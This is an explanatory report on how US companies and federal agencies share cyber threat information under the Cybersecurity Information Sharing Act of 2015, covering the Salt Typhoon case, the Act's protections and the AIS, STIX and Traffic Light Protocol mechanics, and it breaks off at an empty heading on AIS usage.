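# How US companies and government share cyber threat information, and whether AI labs could do the same

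## Why companies and government each see only part of an attack

Cyber threat information is information that helps an organization recognize an attack on its computers, judge how serious it is, or stop it. Private companies in the United States own much of the critical infrastructure that needs this protection, including telephone networks, banks and power grids, but federal agencies hold much of the intelligence about the foreign governments and criminals who break in. Officials have tried since the 1990s to get the two sides to share what they know. The main law to result is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), which protects companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules.

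The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, hunts for intruders on federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure defend theirs. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates intrusions as crimes and can go to court for evidence. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence, which includes the intercepted communications of people and governments abroad. Companies in the same industry share warnings through an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC); Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation* (2025) reports at least 28 of them. CISA also runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), where agencies and companies plan and respond together. The NSA works with companies through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, an unclassified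 hub.

The law is also usually abbreviated as CISA, although Congress passed it three years before creating the agency. Many articles use "CISA" for both, sometimes adding the year when they mean the law. It is safer to use "CISA" only for the agency and call the law the 2015 Act.

### One intrusion from four positions

Salt Typhoon is a useful case because officials have publicly described how they pieced the attack together. The group, which has ties to China's Ministry of State Security, got into nine American telecommunications companies and had probably been active for one to two years before anyone discovered it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Salt Typhoon breach was first detected on federal networks, CISA head says* (2025).

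A telephone company in that position has its own logs. These typically record times, the addresses at each end of a connection, file names, user accounts and the commands someone typed, according to the *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), a handbook from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Nobody else sees the company's network so closely, but the logs cover only that network. They might show a router sending data to an unfamiliar address at night. They can't show whether a competitor's router did the same, or who was renting the machine at the other end. The activity may not even look suspicious. CISA's *Strengthening America's Resilience Against the PRC Cyber Threats* explains that Chinese intruders have often worked through the operating system's own tools, which hides their activity among its normal processes.

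Cloud providers and security companies have a wider view because their products run at many customers. They can notice an address that appears in forty customers' logs, even if it would look unremarkable in any one of them. But each vendor sees mainly its own customers, and what the vendors see barely overlaps. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites work by Bouwman and colleagues, who had full access to the paid feeds of two leading vendors. On the hacker groups that the vendors tracked, the feeds overlapped by 2.5 to 4 percent. A figure that low could also mean that both feeds contain many useless entries, so it doesn't prove that pooling them would catch more intruders. Vendors also use different names for hacker groups. When CISA (2025) announced a joint advisory with the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners on Chinese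 state hackers, it said the activity overlapped with what various companies call Salt Typhoon, OPERATOR PANDA and RedMike.

The FBI can use legal process, such as a court order, to obtain a server's contents, but it first needs to know which server to ask about. The Salt Typhoon hackers worked partly from virtual private servers, which are rented portions of commercial computers. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said in January 2025 that CISA's threat hunters had already found the same hackers on federal networks, but had taken the activity for a separate campaign and given it another name. That finding, together with tips from companies, enabled law enforcement to obtain complete copies of the rented servers. The copies showed how far the campaign reached, and agencies could then notify and help companies that they knew or suspected were victims.

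The NSA mainly sees the foreign side of an attack. In August 2025 it linked the activity to several Chinese companies that supply China's Ministry of State Security and its army, and named three of them. No telephone company could have worked out that link from its logs. But the NSA can see little inside the United States. It normally may not operate domestically and has no authority to track civilian private networks, as CyberScoop's *US lacks visibility into digital espionage at home, NSA boss says* reported from a Senate hearing in March 2021. Foreign hackers know this and rent American servers. "We can't see all the dots," the NSA's director, Paul Nakasone, told the senators, according to Breaking Defense's *Nakasone warns adversaries hack unseen in US* (2021). The hearing came after private companies had exposed two large espionage campaigns, one conducted through SolarWinds' network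 software and the other through Microsoft's Exchange email servers.

Easterly led the agency whose success the account describes, and the account doesn't separate what the federal detection contributed from what the company tips did. It does establish that the case needed both. Combining the information didn't end the problem. In February 2026, Michael Machtinger, a senior FBI official, still called the group a broad threat to companies and government, while praising better cooperation with the telecommunications industry (CyberScoop, 2026).

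### What they exchange, and how long it stays useful

The simplest thing to share is an indicator, a technical trace suggesting that an attack is coming, is under way or has happened. It might be the address of a server that controls malicious software, a deceptive web domain, or a file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Security products automatically check traffic and files against lists of indicators, so they can use a trace found at one company to block the same attack at thousands of others. The 2015 Act's term, "cyber threat indicator", is broader and also includes attack methods and software flaws.

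Indicators are easy to share partly because attackers can easily change them. The security researcher David Bianco's "Pyramid of Pain" ranks kinds of indicators by how much trouble an attacker has when defenders block them. *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026) estimates that recompiling a program to change its hash takes less than an hour, and renting a new server to change an address takes a day or two.

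Those are the times an attacker needs to make a change, but attackers don't always bother to make one. *Learning When to Say Goodbye* (Tostes, Ventura and colleagues, 2023) studied indicators at a company with more than 300,000 employees between 2018 and 2020. Of about 14 million indicators, only 5,789, or roughly one in 2,400, ever matched anything on the network. For most types, about 70 percent of those that matched first did so soon after they were created, but the rest were spread over the whole period, and some took more than a year. Hashes also stayed relevant longer than addresses, the reverse of what the pyramid suggests. The likely reason is that a hash always identifies the same file, whereas an abandoned address passes to another customer of the hosting company, and blocking it then only causes trouble.

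Indicators also arrive late. In *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected the addresses and domains that 16 providers published for six critical software flaws. The first ones appeared between 2 and 30 days after the flaw became public. The slowest case was a flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a file-transfer program. Providers published nothing for a month, then 98 percent of the eventual list within about five days. Six flaws make a small sample, but they show that defenders who rely on such lists can wait as long as a month for the first indicators.

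Techniques stay useful for longer because an attacker has to redesign the operation to get around a defense built on them, which can take months. A technique describes how an attacker behaves, for example breaking in through a certain kind of router and then using stolen administrator passwords to move between machines. (Specialists write "TTPs", for tactics, techniques and procedures.) But techniques take intensive work to discover, and they identify an attacker less precisely than a hash does, according to *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023). In January 2023, one open exchange, AlienVault, held about 5.5 million file hashes of the most common type and 631 profiles of attacker groups.

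A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has yet done so. Knowing about a flaw helps defenders most before attackers know about it, and that period has shrunk. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces data from the Zero Day Clock project, in which the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its first exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026. The figure covers only flaws that somebody did exploit, and same-day cases count as zero. The choice of average also affects such figures. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a study of 3,164 flaws with public attack code, where the code appeared after a median of 2 days but a mean of 91, because a few late cases raised the mean. Flaws remain useful to attackers after disclosure. In an older study that the same paper describes, of 18 flaws that attackers had used in secret,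 the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times once the flaws became public. A warning therefore remains useful for as long as people run the unrepaired software.

An incident report is one victim's account of an attack. It usually comes too late to save that victim, and it mainly helps others find the same intruder or shows an agency how widespread a campaign is. No one seems to have measured how long such reports stay useful. In the Salt Typhoon case, CISA's earlier finding on federal networks became most useful later, once officials understood that it was part of that campaign. A separate 2022 law requires certain organizations to report incidents and ransom payments to the government, whereas sharing under the 2015 Act is voluntary. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes the mandatory reports as occasional and one-way,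 and the voluntary sharing as continual and running in every direction.

Finally, attribution is a judgment about who was responsible. It takes a long time to produce, but it also stays valid for a long time because a contractor for Chinese intelligence can't change its identity as easily as its server. Knowing which group is interested in their industry helps network administrators decide which techniques to prepare for, although they can't block the Ministry of State Security itself. Governments need attribution more than companies do because they use it for indictments, sanctions and diplomacy.

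### Sharing information and acting together

Most of what follows from these exchanges is information sharing in the narrow sense, where one party tells another something and the recipient decides what to do with it. In November 2021 the FBI, CISA and their Australian and British counterparts published an advisory on a state-sponsored hacking group known in the industry as APT33. According to Paine and colleagues, it contained an overview of the group's techniques, eight hashes and three addresses. A hospital or refinery could load the hashes and addresses into its firewall the same afternoon or ignore them, without having to tell the agencies which it had done.

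In operational collaboration, companies and agencies agree on a plan and each carries out part of it. After the Chinese intrusions, CISA used the JCDC to start a planning effort with technology, communications and security companies. The participants were to combine what each could see of the internet, work out what the Chinese groups were targeting, and put countermeasures in place, both within single companies and across the wider internet. A company that takes part commits staff and may have to change its own products or networks, so it has to trust the other participants much more than a company that only reads an advisory does. CISA's January 2025 description of the effort gives its aims but no results.

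### From the sector centers to the 2015 Act

A 1998 directive from President Bill Clinton encouraged industries to set up the sector centers that became the ISACs. Many companies joined but still kept quiet about their weaknesses, often for legal reasons. *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing* (Nolan, 2015), an analysis written for Congress, found that a company sharing threat data might face civil or even criminal liability under a range of federal and state laws. It was unclear how general privacy and antitrust law applied to such sharing, which made the risk hard to estimate. Companies also worried that if they gave data to the government, a journalist or competitor might obtain it through a public records request, they might lose intellectual property rights in it, or a regulator might use it against them.

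Congress tried for several years to fix this and failed. The Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, introduced in 2011, offered companies broad immunity. The House passed it in 2012 and 2013, but the Senate never voted on it. The White House threatened a veto both times, saying the privacy protections were too weak and the immunity went too far. A 2012 Senate bill combined information sharing with security standards for critical infrastructure. Business groups attacked the standards as regulation, and a filibuster blocked the bill. A narrower bill from the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2014 never reached the floor.

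The two sides' dispute over privacy was largely about the immunity clause. Immunity reassured company lawyers because it blocked lawsuits by customers, but those lawsuits were the customers' remedy if a company shared too much about them. Civil liberties groups also expected the data to end up with the NSA, a fear that was hard to dismiss after Edward Snowden's disclosures about the agency's surveillance in June 2013.

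The breaches of 2014 and early 2015 strengthened the other side of the argument. Nolan's list includes the retailer Target, which lost the personal details of up to 70 million people, JPMorgan Chase, which lost contact information for about 76 million households, and Sony Pictures. Congress passed the 2015 Act that December as part of a larger cybersecurity law. Privacy and the government's use of the data were still the main points of dispute. The compromise kept sharing voluntary, required the removal of certain personal information, and set the law to expire after ten years. *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains the expiry date as a way to make lawmakers revisit the liability protections and civil liberties. Congress has since let the law lapse twice and revived it each time. A stopgap now keeps it in force until December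 11, 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that banks, utilities and other industries want its protections extended through 2035.

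## What the 2015 Act permits, protects and requires

The 2015 Act permits companies to share threat information and protects those that meet its conditions. A company that misses a condition commits no offense under the Act, but it loses the Act's protection for that disclosure and must rely on other law that allows it. When Congress revived the law in November 2025, it changed only the expiry date, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reauthorized through January 2026*. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice give the most detailed official reading of the terms in their *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024). The guidance has no legal force, so a court could read the Act differently.

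### What counts as threat information

Congress defined a cybersecurity threat as an action, on or through an information system, that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or the information in it. (Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the data.) The words "may result" make the definition broad enough that a company can share what it has seen before any damage occurs.

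Under the Act, actions that the First Amendment protects, such as posting a political opinion, are never cybersecurity threats. Nor is an action that "solely" violates a consumer's terms of service or license agreement. This exclusion covers a customer who opens a second account to get another free trial, but not one who logs in with someone else's stolen password, because that customer also gains unauthorized access to the other person's data. As DHS and DOJ point out, many terms of service forbid conduct that would be a threat anyway. The exclusion matters more to AI labs, because their terms forbid some kinds of misuse that involve no break-in.

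The Act also covers security vulnerabilities, which it defines as any feature of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control.

A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" something listed in the Act. The examples here come from DHS and DOJ guidance.

| What the information describes | Example |
|---|---|
| Malicious reconnaissance | Log entries in which one address seems to be testing whether a company's website software lacks a recent repair |
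| A way to defeat a security control or exploit a vulnerability | A researcher's technique for getting into an industrial control system |
| A vulnerability | A flaw that a software publisher found in its own product |
| A way to trick a legitimate user into letting an attacker in | The sender's address, link and attachment from a malicious email |
| Command and control, meaning how an attacker directs hijacked machines | The addresses of the servers that send the orders |
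| Actual or potential harm from an incident | The types of engineering files that intruders copied |

The list ends with a catch-all for "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat", but only if no other law prohibits disclosing it.

The word "necessary" limits how much a company can share. DHS and DOJ give the example of a hacked personal computer. The Act covers sharing the indicators that an investigator extracts from the hard drive, but it may not cover sharing a full copy, because much of what is on the drive probably has nothing to do with the attack. Sharing network logs in bulk may fall outside the Act for the same reason. A company can include background if others need it to recognize the threat, such as examples of a user's normal logins alongside the suspicious ones.

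The name of a victim organization can also be an indicator. Attackers sometimes work from rented cloud servers, as the Salt Typhoon hackers did. A cloud provider that discovers this can tell the government which organizations the attacker has reached, so that someone can warn them. Like all sharing under the Act, naming a victim must have a "cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting an information system, or the information in it, from a threat or vulnerability. A researcher has such a purpose when telling a software supplier's customers that the supplier was hacked so that they can check their own networks, but a competitor who tells them in order to win their business does not.

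The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act's definitions don't explicitly cover operational technology, the equipment that controls physical systems such as pipelines, or edge devices such as home routers. DHS and DOJ still treat information about attacks on industrial control systems as shareable. One of their nine examples is a municipal utility that reports unexpected traffic from a control system.

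A defensive measure is an action, device, technique or similar step used on an information system to detect, prevent or reduce a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. Examples include a firewall rule that blocks malicious traffic and a program that searches stored traffic for anomalies. The definition excludes anything that destroys, disables, substantially harms or gives unauthorized access to someone else's system without the owner's consent. The Act therefore doesn't authorize a company to "hack back", for example by breaking into a hacker's server to delete files the hacker stole.

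### Permission to monitor, defend and share

The Act authorizes three activities. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*, a company may monitor its own networks and those of partners that consent. It may operate defensive measures on its own systems, or on another organization's with written consent. It may also share indicators and defensive measures with other companies and with federal, state or local government, and receive them, as long as it protects classified information. Foreign companies can take part, but foreign governments can't. An American company that warns Britain's cyber agency therefore gets none of the Act's protections, although the Act doesn't prohibit the warning.

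These activities are lawful "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so the Act overrides conflicting laws as long as a company meets the Act's conditions. Monitoring a network means inspecting its traffic, including people's messages. Federal wiretap law restricts who may intercept messages, and related laws restrict who may pass them on. Without the phrase, a company's lawyers would have to find an exception in every law that might apply. According to Mondaq's *CISA 2015 Congress faces Sept 30 deadline to reauthorize vital cybersecurity law*, the override removed the risk of frivolous suits under the Wiretap Act, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act and similar state laws. DHS and DOJ read the phrase as overriding criminal laws as well as civil ones. A separate clause overrides state laws, including data privacy laws, to the extent that they restrict what the Act permits.

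The override is weaker for the catch-all category of indicators because that category excludes anything that another law forbids a company to disclose.

A company can use the Act to share only indicators and defensive measures, and only for a cybersecurity purpose. It must first remove certain personal information. It must also guard the shared information against unauthorized access and respect any lawful limits that the original source set, such as a request not to pass a warning on.

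### Which personal details a company must remove

Before sharing an indicator, a company must review it and remove any information that it knows is about a specific person, or identifies one, unless that information is directly related to the threat. Staff can do this by hand or configure software to do it. The company doesn't have to remove details that it doesn't know are personal when it shares them.

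A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a malicious file or giving up a password. The sender's address, subject line, link and attachment all help others recognize the attack, so a company sharing the email can include them, even if the address contains somebody's name. It usually has to remove the recipients' names. If the attacker chose the recipients for their jobs, a description such as "senior management" is normally enough for other companies. Occasionally only the exact name is useful. If an attacker takes over one employee's account at a large corporation and sends phishing emails from it, other companies need the address of that account, because they can't sensibly treat every message from the corporation as suspect.

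DHS and DOJ also list information that privacy laws protect and that rarely relates to a threat, including medical records, personnel files, purchase histories, school transcripts, bank statements and data about children under 13. They advise particular care with the text of people's messages, where such details are more likely to appear.

Privacy rules often protect any information that someone could link to a person. The 2015 Act's test is looser because it depends on what the company knows at the time. A home internet address could pass the review if the company doesn't know whose it is. The Act also doesn't expressly require companies to remove unrelated personal information from defensive measures, although DHS and DOJ advise companies to treat them the same way, since a defensive measure may contain an indicator. Companies have a strong reason to take the review seriously, because one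 that leaves in personal details it knows to be unrelated loses the liability shield and the Act's other protections for that sharing.

### What each protection covers

The protections correspond closely to the legal risks that Nolan described before Congress passed the Act. The most powerful is the liability shield. *Protection from liability*, in the U.S. Code (2024), requires courts to promptly dismiss any suit against a private entity over monitoring or sharing done in accordance with the Act. The shield also covers companies that receive the information. State and local governments don't get it unless they provide utility services such as electricity or water.

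The Act's liability shield doesn't cover operating defensive measures, as WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) points out. The Congressional Research Service's summary lists "implementing protective actions" as covered, but the statute's text provides immunity only for monitoring, sharing and receiving. If a company's new firewall rule cuts off a harmless business, the shield won't stop that business from suing.

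The Act's liability protection also doesn't cover the breach itself. Customers whose data was stolen can still sue the company over weak security, though not for warning others about the attack. If the company submits information to a separate CISA program, Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, and the program accepts it, nobody can use the submission directly in a civil case without the company's consent. Companies can use the program and the 2015 Act for the same information if they meet the conditions of both.

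Competitors that exchange information also have to consider antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrict competition. The Act exempts private entities that exchange indicators and defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose, or that help each other prevent, investigate or contain an attack. The exemption doesn't cover price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, or exchanging price information, customer lists or plans for future competition. In May 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already stated that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, repeating a conclusion the Justice Department had reached in 2000. But their statement doesn't bind private parties, who can also bring antitrust suits.

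Indicators and defensive measures that a company gives the federal government are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request government records. They are also exempt from state and local records laws.

A company that gives information to the federal government under the Act doesn't waive legal privilege or trade secret protection. Ordinarily, a company that shows its lawyers' confidential analysis to an outsider risks losing the right to withhold it from an opponent in court, and disclosing a trade secret risks ending its protection, which depends on secrecy. DHS and DOJ don't list this protection against waiver among those for sharing between companies. A company can also designate what it gives the government as commercial, financial and proprietary information, and agencies must then treat it that way.

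The Act also bars federal, state and local governments from using shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement actions. However, agencies with specific authority over cybersecurity may use the information to inform new rules about information systems. If several warnings showed that attackers were getting in through old routers, such an agency could propose a rule about old routers, but it couldn't use the warnings to penalize the companies that sent them. Sharing is also exempt from the rules that restrict private contact with officials who are deciding a matter, such as a proposed regulation.

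The government may use the shared information only for purposes listed in the Act. Agencies may use it for a cybersecurity purpose, or to identify a threat, its source or a vulnerability. They may also use it to respond to specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, and to serious threats to children. The Act also lets them use it to investigate and prosecute certain crimes, including identity theft, computer fraud, espionage and theft of trade secrets.

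### Why the route to the government matters

When companies share with each other, the liability shield applies however they send the information. To get the same protection when sharing with the federal government, a company must use a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security or fit one of two exceptions. To use the channel, it can connect to the department's automated exchange, AIS, fill in a form on CISA's website or simply send CISA an email. The submission doesn't need any special wording.

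Under the first exception, a company that has already sent an indicator through the channel can discuss it with another federal agency to describe the threat or develop a defense. The second exception allows a regulated company to tell its own federal regulator about a threat without going through the channel, and then to follow up with other agencies. In either case, the shield covers only the indicators and defensive measures in the conversation, and the company still has to meet the Act's other conditions.

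Under this condition, a civilian department receives the information first. It must automatically pass what it receives to the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury, and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, following written privacy procedures. The Act allows the president to set up an additional channel at another agency, but not at the Defense Department or the NSA, probably because civil liberties groups feared that the NSA would gain access to the data. The condition offers only limited protection against this, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department and information from the channel can still reach it, though only after a civilian agency has handled it.

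A company that shares information directly with the FBI or NSA instead of through the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) channel loses the liability shield for that disclosure unless an exception applies, even if the FBI immediately forwards the information to DHS. The company keeps the permission to share despite conflicting laws, the exemption from public-records requests, its privilege and trade-secret protection, and the limits on government use. DHS and DOJ added a note to the 2024 edition of their guidance clarifying that the permission overrides conflicting laws even where the liability shield doesn't apply.

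How much the missing liability protection matters would depend on the lawsuit. If a customer sued under a privacy statute, the company could argue that the 2015 Act permitted the disclosure despite that statute. That argument might be weaker against a negligence claim, which may not rest on any law that conflicts with the Act. DHS and DOJ think that sharing with law enforcement generally raises no liability issues, particularly when a company is reporting a crime, and the Act doesn't change that older practice. Their view doesn't clearly cover sharing with the NSA, which isn't a law enforcement agency.

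### A bank finds malware

Suppose a bank's security team finds malware on a server in its loan department. An employee had opened an attachment to a fake invoice, and the malware has been sending files to a rented computer abroad. The team has the malicious file, its hash, the rented computer's address and the email that started the attack. It also has the names of 30 employees who received the email, copies of the customer files the intruders took, and a memo from the bank's lawyers.

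The Act authorizes the monitoring that found the malware and protects against lawsuits over it. The Act also authorizes the firewall rule that the team writes to block the rented computer, but it doesn't protect against lawsuits over that rule. If the hosting company has since given the computer's address to an innocent customer, that customer could still sue.

The team can then share the malicious file, the hash, the rented computer's address and the sender's address as indicators, and the firewall rule as a defensive measure. It can also describe the types of customer files that the intruders took, but it leaves out the files themselves and the lawyers' memo. It replaces the 30 names with "loan officers".

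The first bank phones a rival bank and sends it the package. The permission to share overrides conflicting privacy laws, the liability shield protects both banks, and the antitrust exemption applies because they are private companies exchanging threat information. The first bank can ask its rival not to pass the warning on, and the rival must respect that. The privilege protection doesn't apply, so the first bank has a good reason to hold back the memo. The public-records exemption and the limits on government use don't apply yet, because no government has the information.

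The financial sector's ISAC is a private organization, so the bank gets the same protections when sharing with it as it did when sharing with its rival. The law treats each transfer of the information as a separate act of sharing, and whoever passes it on must meet the conditions. If the ISAC adds unrelated personal details and sends the result to the government, it loses its own protection, but nothing the ISAC does affects the bank's protection.

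The bank emails the same package to CISA. The email counts as using the Department of Homeland Security's channel, so the shield applies. The package is also exempt from public-records requests and keeps any privilege and trade-secret protection, and regulators can use it only in limited ways. The bank still has to file any incident report its regulator requires, because voluntary sharing doesn't satisfy a reporting duty.

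The bank now contacts the NSA to ask whether the rented computer belongs to a foreign intelligence service. Because it has already sent the indicators to CISA, it can discuss them with the NSA under the follow-up exception and keep the liability shield. If it had called the NSA first, it would have had the same protections except the shield. If it later finds unrelated malware, it would need to go to CISA first again to keep the shield, because the exception covers only indicators it has already shared.

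| Recipient | Overrides conflicting laws | Liability shield | Antitrust exemption | Public-records exemption | Privilege and trade secrets preserved | Limits on regulatory use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival bank | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| ISAC | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| CISA, by email | Yes | Yes | Not relevant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NSA, following up with CISA's indicators | Yes | Yes | Not relevant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
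| NSA, before CISA or a regulator | Yes | No | Not relevant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A bank with a federal regulator could also report the threat to that regulator first. The Act would protect it from liability for that report, and the bank could then follow up with the NSA without having emailed CISA.

### The privacy objection and the official reviews

The Act's text partly supports the privacy objection that critics raised in 2015. The Act overrides privacy laws that would otherwise restrict disclosure, and it stops the people affected from suing a company that followed the rules. The company has to remove only information it knows is personal and unrelated to the threat, and a customer might never find out that a bank had shared a detail about them. The government can then use what it receives to prosecute crimes that may have little to do with the original attack.

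Supporters can reply that a typical indicator is a file hash or a server address, which contains nothing about a customer's private life. The definition excludes anything that isn't necessary to describe the threat, and a company that ignores the privacy conditions loses the Act's protections. A federal agency must also notify an American if it learns that someone shared their personal information in violation of the Act. This reply is convincing for hashes and addresses but weaker for emails and records of user behavior, where a company has to judge which personal details others need.

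Official reviews have found no violations of the privacy rules in recent years. Every two years, the inspectors general of seven federal agencies must report on how those agencies have carried out the Act. The latest review, the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), covers 2023 and 2024. The inspectors general found that the agencies hadn't shared any personal information unrelated to a threat, had received no notices about a failure to remove such information, and knew of no harm to Americans' privacy or civil liberties.

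These findings are good evidence that the agencies followed the rules, but they don't settle the wider objection. The reviews cover information that passes through the federal government, so they reveal little about what one bank sends another. The lack of notices or known harm is also less reassuring because the people affected may not know that anyone shared their information. And an agency can follow every rule and still handle personal details, if they are directly related to a threat.

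A dispute over speech is now blocking a long-term renewal in Congress. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, wants an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict what people post, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul objects to CISA's efforts under President Biden to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Biden administration denied that this work had infringed on free speech, according to Starks's *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026). Under the 2015 Act, speech protected by the First Amendment can't be a cybersecurity threat, so the law provides little basis for such efforts. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing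 the law with the agency, which is also abbreviated CISA.

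## How indicators travel between machines and through sector centers

The bank that emailed its indicators to CISA could also have had its computers send them automatically through Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which the Department of Homeland Security launched in 2016. Other participants' software can collect an indicator from AIS and start blocking the attack without anyone reading an email. The bank could also send the indicator to the financial sector's ISAC, which reaches a narrower group more likely to face the same attackers.

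### How a company submits an indicator

To use AIS, the bank first accepts the terms of use, signs an agreement on securing the connection, and tells CISA which internet address it will connect from. It also buys a digital certificate that proves its identity and costs about $200, according to CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2021). CISA charges nothing.

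Suppose the bank wants to share the address of the rented computer that received its stolen files. It writes the indicator in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format that different companies' security products can read. A STIX file consists of objects. The indicator object gives the address to look for, the date from which the warning applies, the kind of activity involved and, optionally, the bank's confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. A second object identifies the bank. The bank can add an object for the malware, and another recording that the malware communicates with the address. STIX can also link a hacking group to a technique it uses, as *DisCTI* (2026) explains.

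The bank's software then sends the objects to CISA's server using TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information), a standard method for exchanging threat information between machines. Some security products include TAXII, and free programs for it are also available. A company without it can use CISA's web form or email, but this is slower because a CISA analyst has to process the submission.

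AIS supports only part of STIX. In 2021 it couldn't carry the STIX objects for describing a whole incident or attaching a file. The bank could send the hash of the malicious file through AIS but would need another way to send the file itself.

### How CISA checks and labels the indicator

The 2015 Act already requires the bank to remove unrelated personal details, and AIS checks for them again. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS)* (2016) describes how the first version did this. STIX had several thousand fields, and AIS automatically deleted the contents of any field not considered directly related to a threat. Software then checked the remaining fields. It could easily confirm that a server address field contained something in the form of an address, and some other fields accepted only words from a fixed list.

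If the software couldn't determine whether a field contained unrelated personal information, a human analyst reviewed it. Once an analyst approved a value, AIS could recognize it automatically the next time. The department expected most submissions to pass without human review. The current version of AIS also combines automatic detection with human review.

The bank can let everyone, only federal agencies, or no other participants see its name, and CISA hides the name if the bank doesn't choose. CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Identity Anonymization Process* (2021) gives the example of a company called Foo Inc., which becomes "LeakyRunningChair123" and keeps that pseudonym in later submissions. Lasting pseudonyms let recipients distinguish a careful contributor from a careless one, which they couldn't do in the first version of AIS because it put the same government name on every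 anonymous submission.

These pseudonyms have some weaknesses. In CISA's example, the new identity still shows that Foo Inc. is a technology company. This helps recipients judge whether a warning is relevant to them, but it could help them guess the company's name if few companies in that sector take part. A company can also expose itself by submitting something anonymously and then sending an update under its real name. And the only AIS label that marks information as proprietary also reveals the submitter's name to all participants.

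CISA then rates the indicator by running it through four automatic checks, which CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment* (2021) sets out. For an address that a participant reports as malicious, they work as follows:

1. If the address is on a list of known harmless ones, CISA rates the warning "improbable".
2. If not, but CISA has already observed it, for example through a sensor protecting a network, the rating is "confirmed".
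3. If CISA hasn't observed it but an analyst has verified it before, the rating is "probably true".
4. If only another source of threat information confirms it, the rating is "possibly true". Everything else is "doubtfully true".

The ratings help recipients filter out errors, but they put new discoveries at a disadvantage. If the bank is the first to find the rented computer, CISA will rate its warning "doubtfully true", however strong the bank's evidence, and the STIX file will record that rating as "disagree". A recipient that discards everything marked "disagree" will miss some of the newest warnings. It can reduce this risk by also checking the bank's confidence score, if there is one.

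### How the Traffic Light Protocol limits onward sharing

AIS distributes indicators through three feeds. The public feed goes to companies, state and local governments, ISACs and foreign partners, and the federal feed goes to federal agencies. The third and smallest serves critical infrastructure companies and others that have signed a separate agreement with CISA.

The bank controls how far its indicator travels by marking it with a color from the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that security teams around the world use. FIRST, an international association of such teams, maintains the protocol and in 2022 renamed "white" to "clear" and added a stricter form of amber that keeps information inside the recipient's organization.

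| Color | Who may receive the information | What AIS does with a company's submission |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the people to whom the sender gives it | Rejects it; the company must email CISA instead |
| Amber | The recipient's organization and its clients, if they need it | Sends it to the federal feed only |
| Green | The wider security community, but not the public | Sends it to the public and federal feeds |
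| White, now clear | Anyone | Sends it to the public and federal feeds |

If the bank chooses no color, AIS treats the indicator as green, according to CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) 2.0 Submission Guide* (2021). The colors rely on participants agreeing to respect them, since nothing about them physically prevents a company from forwarding a warning. If a company ignores the colors, others may stop sharing with it.

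These choices don't suit a bank that wants to warn other banks but not every company in AIS. Marking the indicator amber would keep it from the other banks, while marking it green would send it to participants in every sector and abroad. AIS has no feed for a single industry, which is a reason to use an ISAC.

### The same indicator in a sector center

ISACs are mostly nonprofit organizations that their member companies run and pay for. The bank sends its ISAC the rented computer's address, marked amber, and describes the fake invoice that started the attack. The ISAC's analysts can compare the report with what other banks have seen and ask the bank questions. They can then warn the other members by website, email or automated feed, leaving out the bank's name if the bank prefers.

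Under the amber label, another member may block the address on its own network and warn clients who need to know, but may not post the address online or pass it to a retailer that isn't a client. If the bank later changes the label to green, the warning can also go to ISACs in other industries.

Some ISACs also take part in AIS. An ISAC can forward a member's indicator to CISA if the label allows it, and can pass indicators from AIS to its members. CISA advises small companies that can't afford the staff and equipment for AIS to share indicators through an ISAC, or through CISA's own web form or email.

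### How many organizations use AIS

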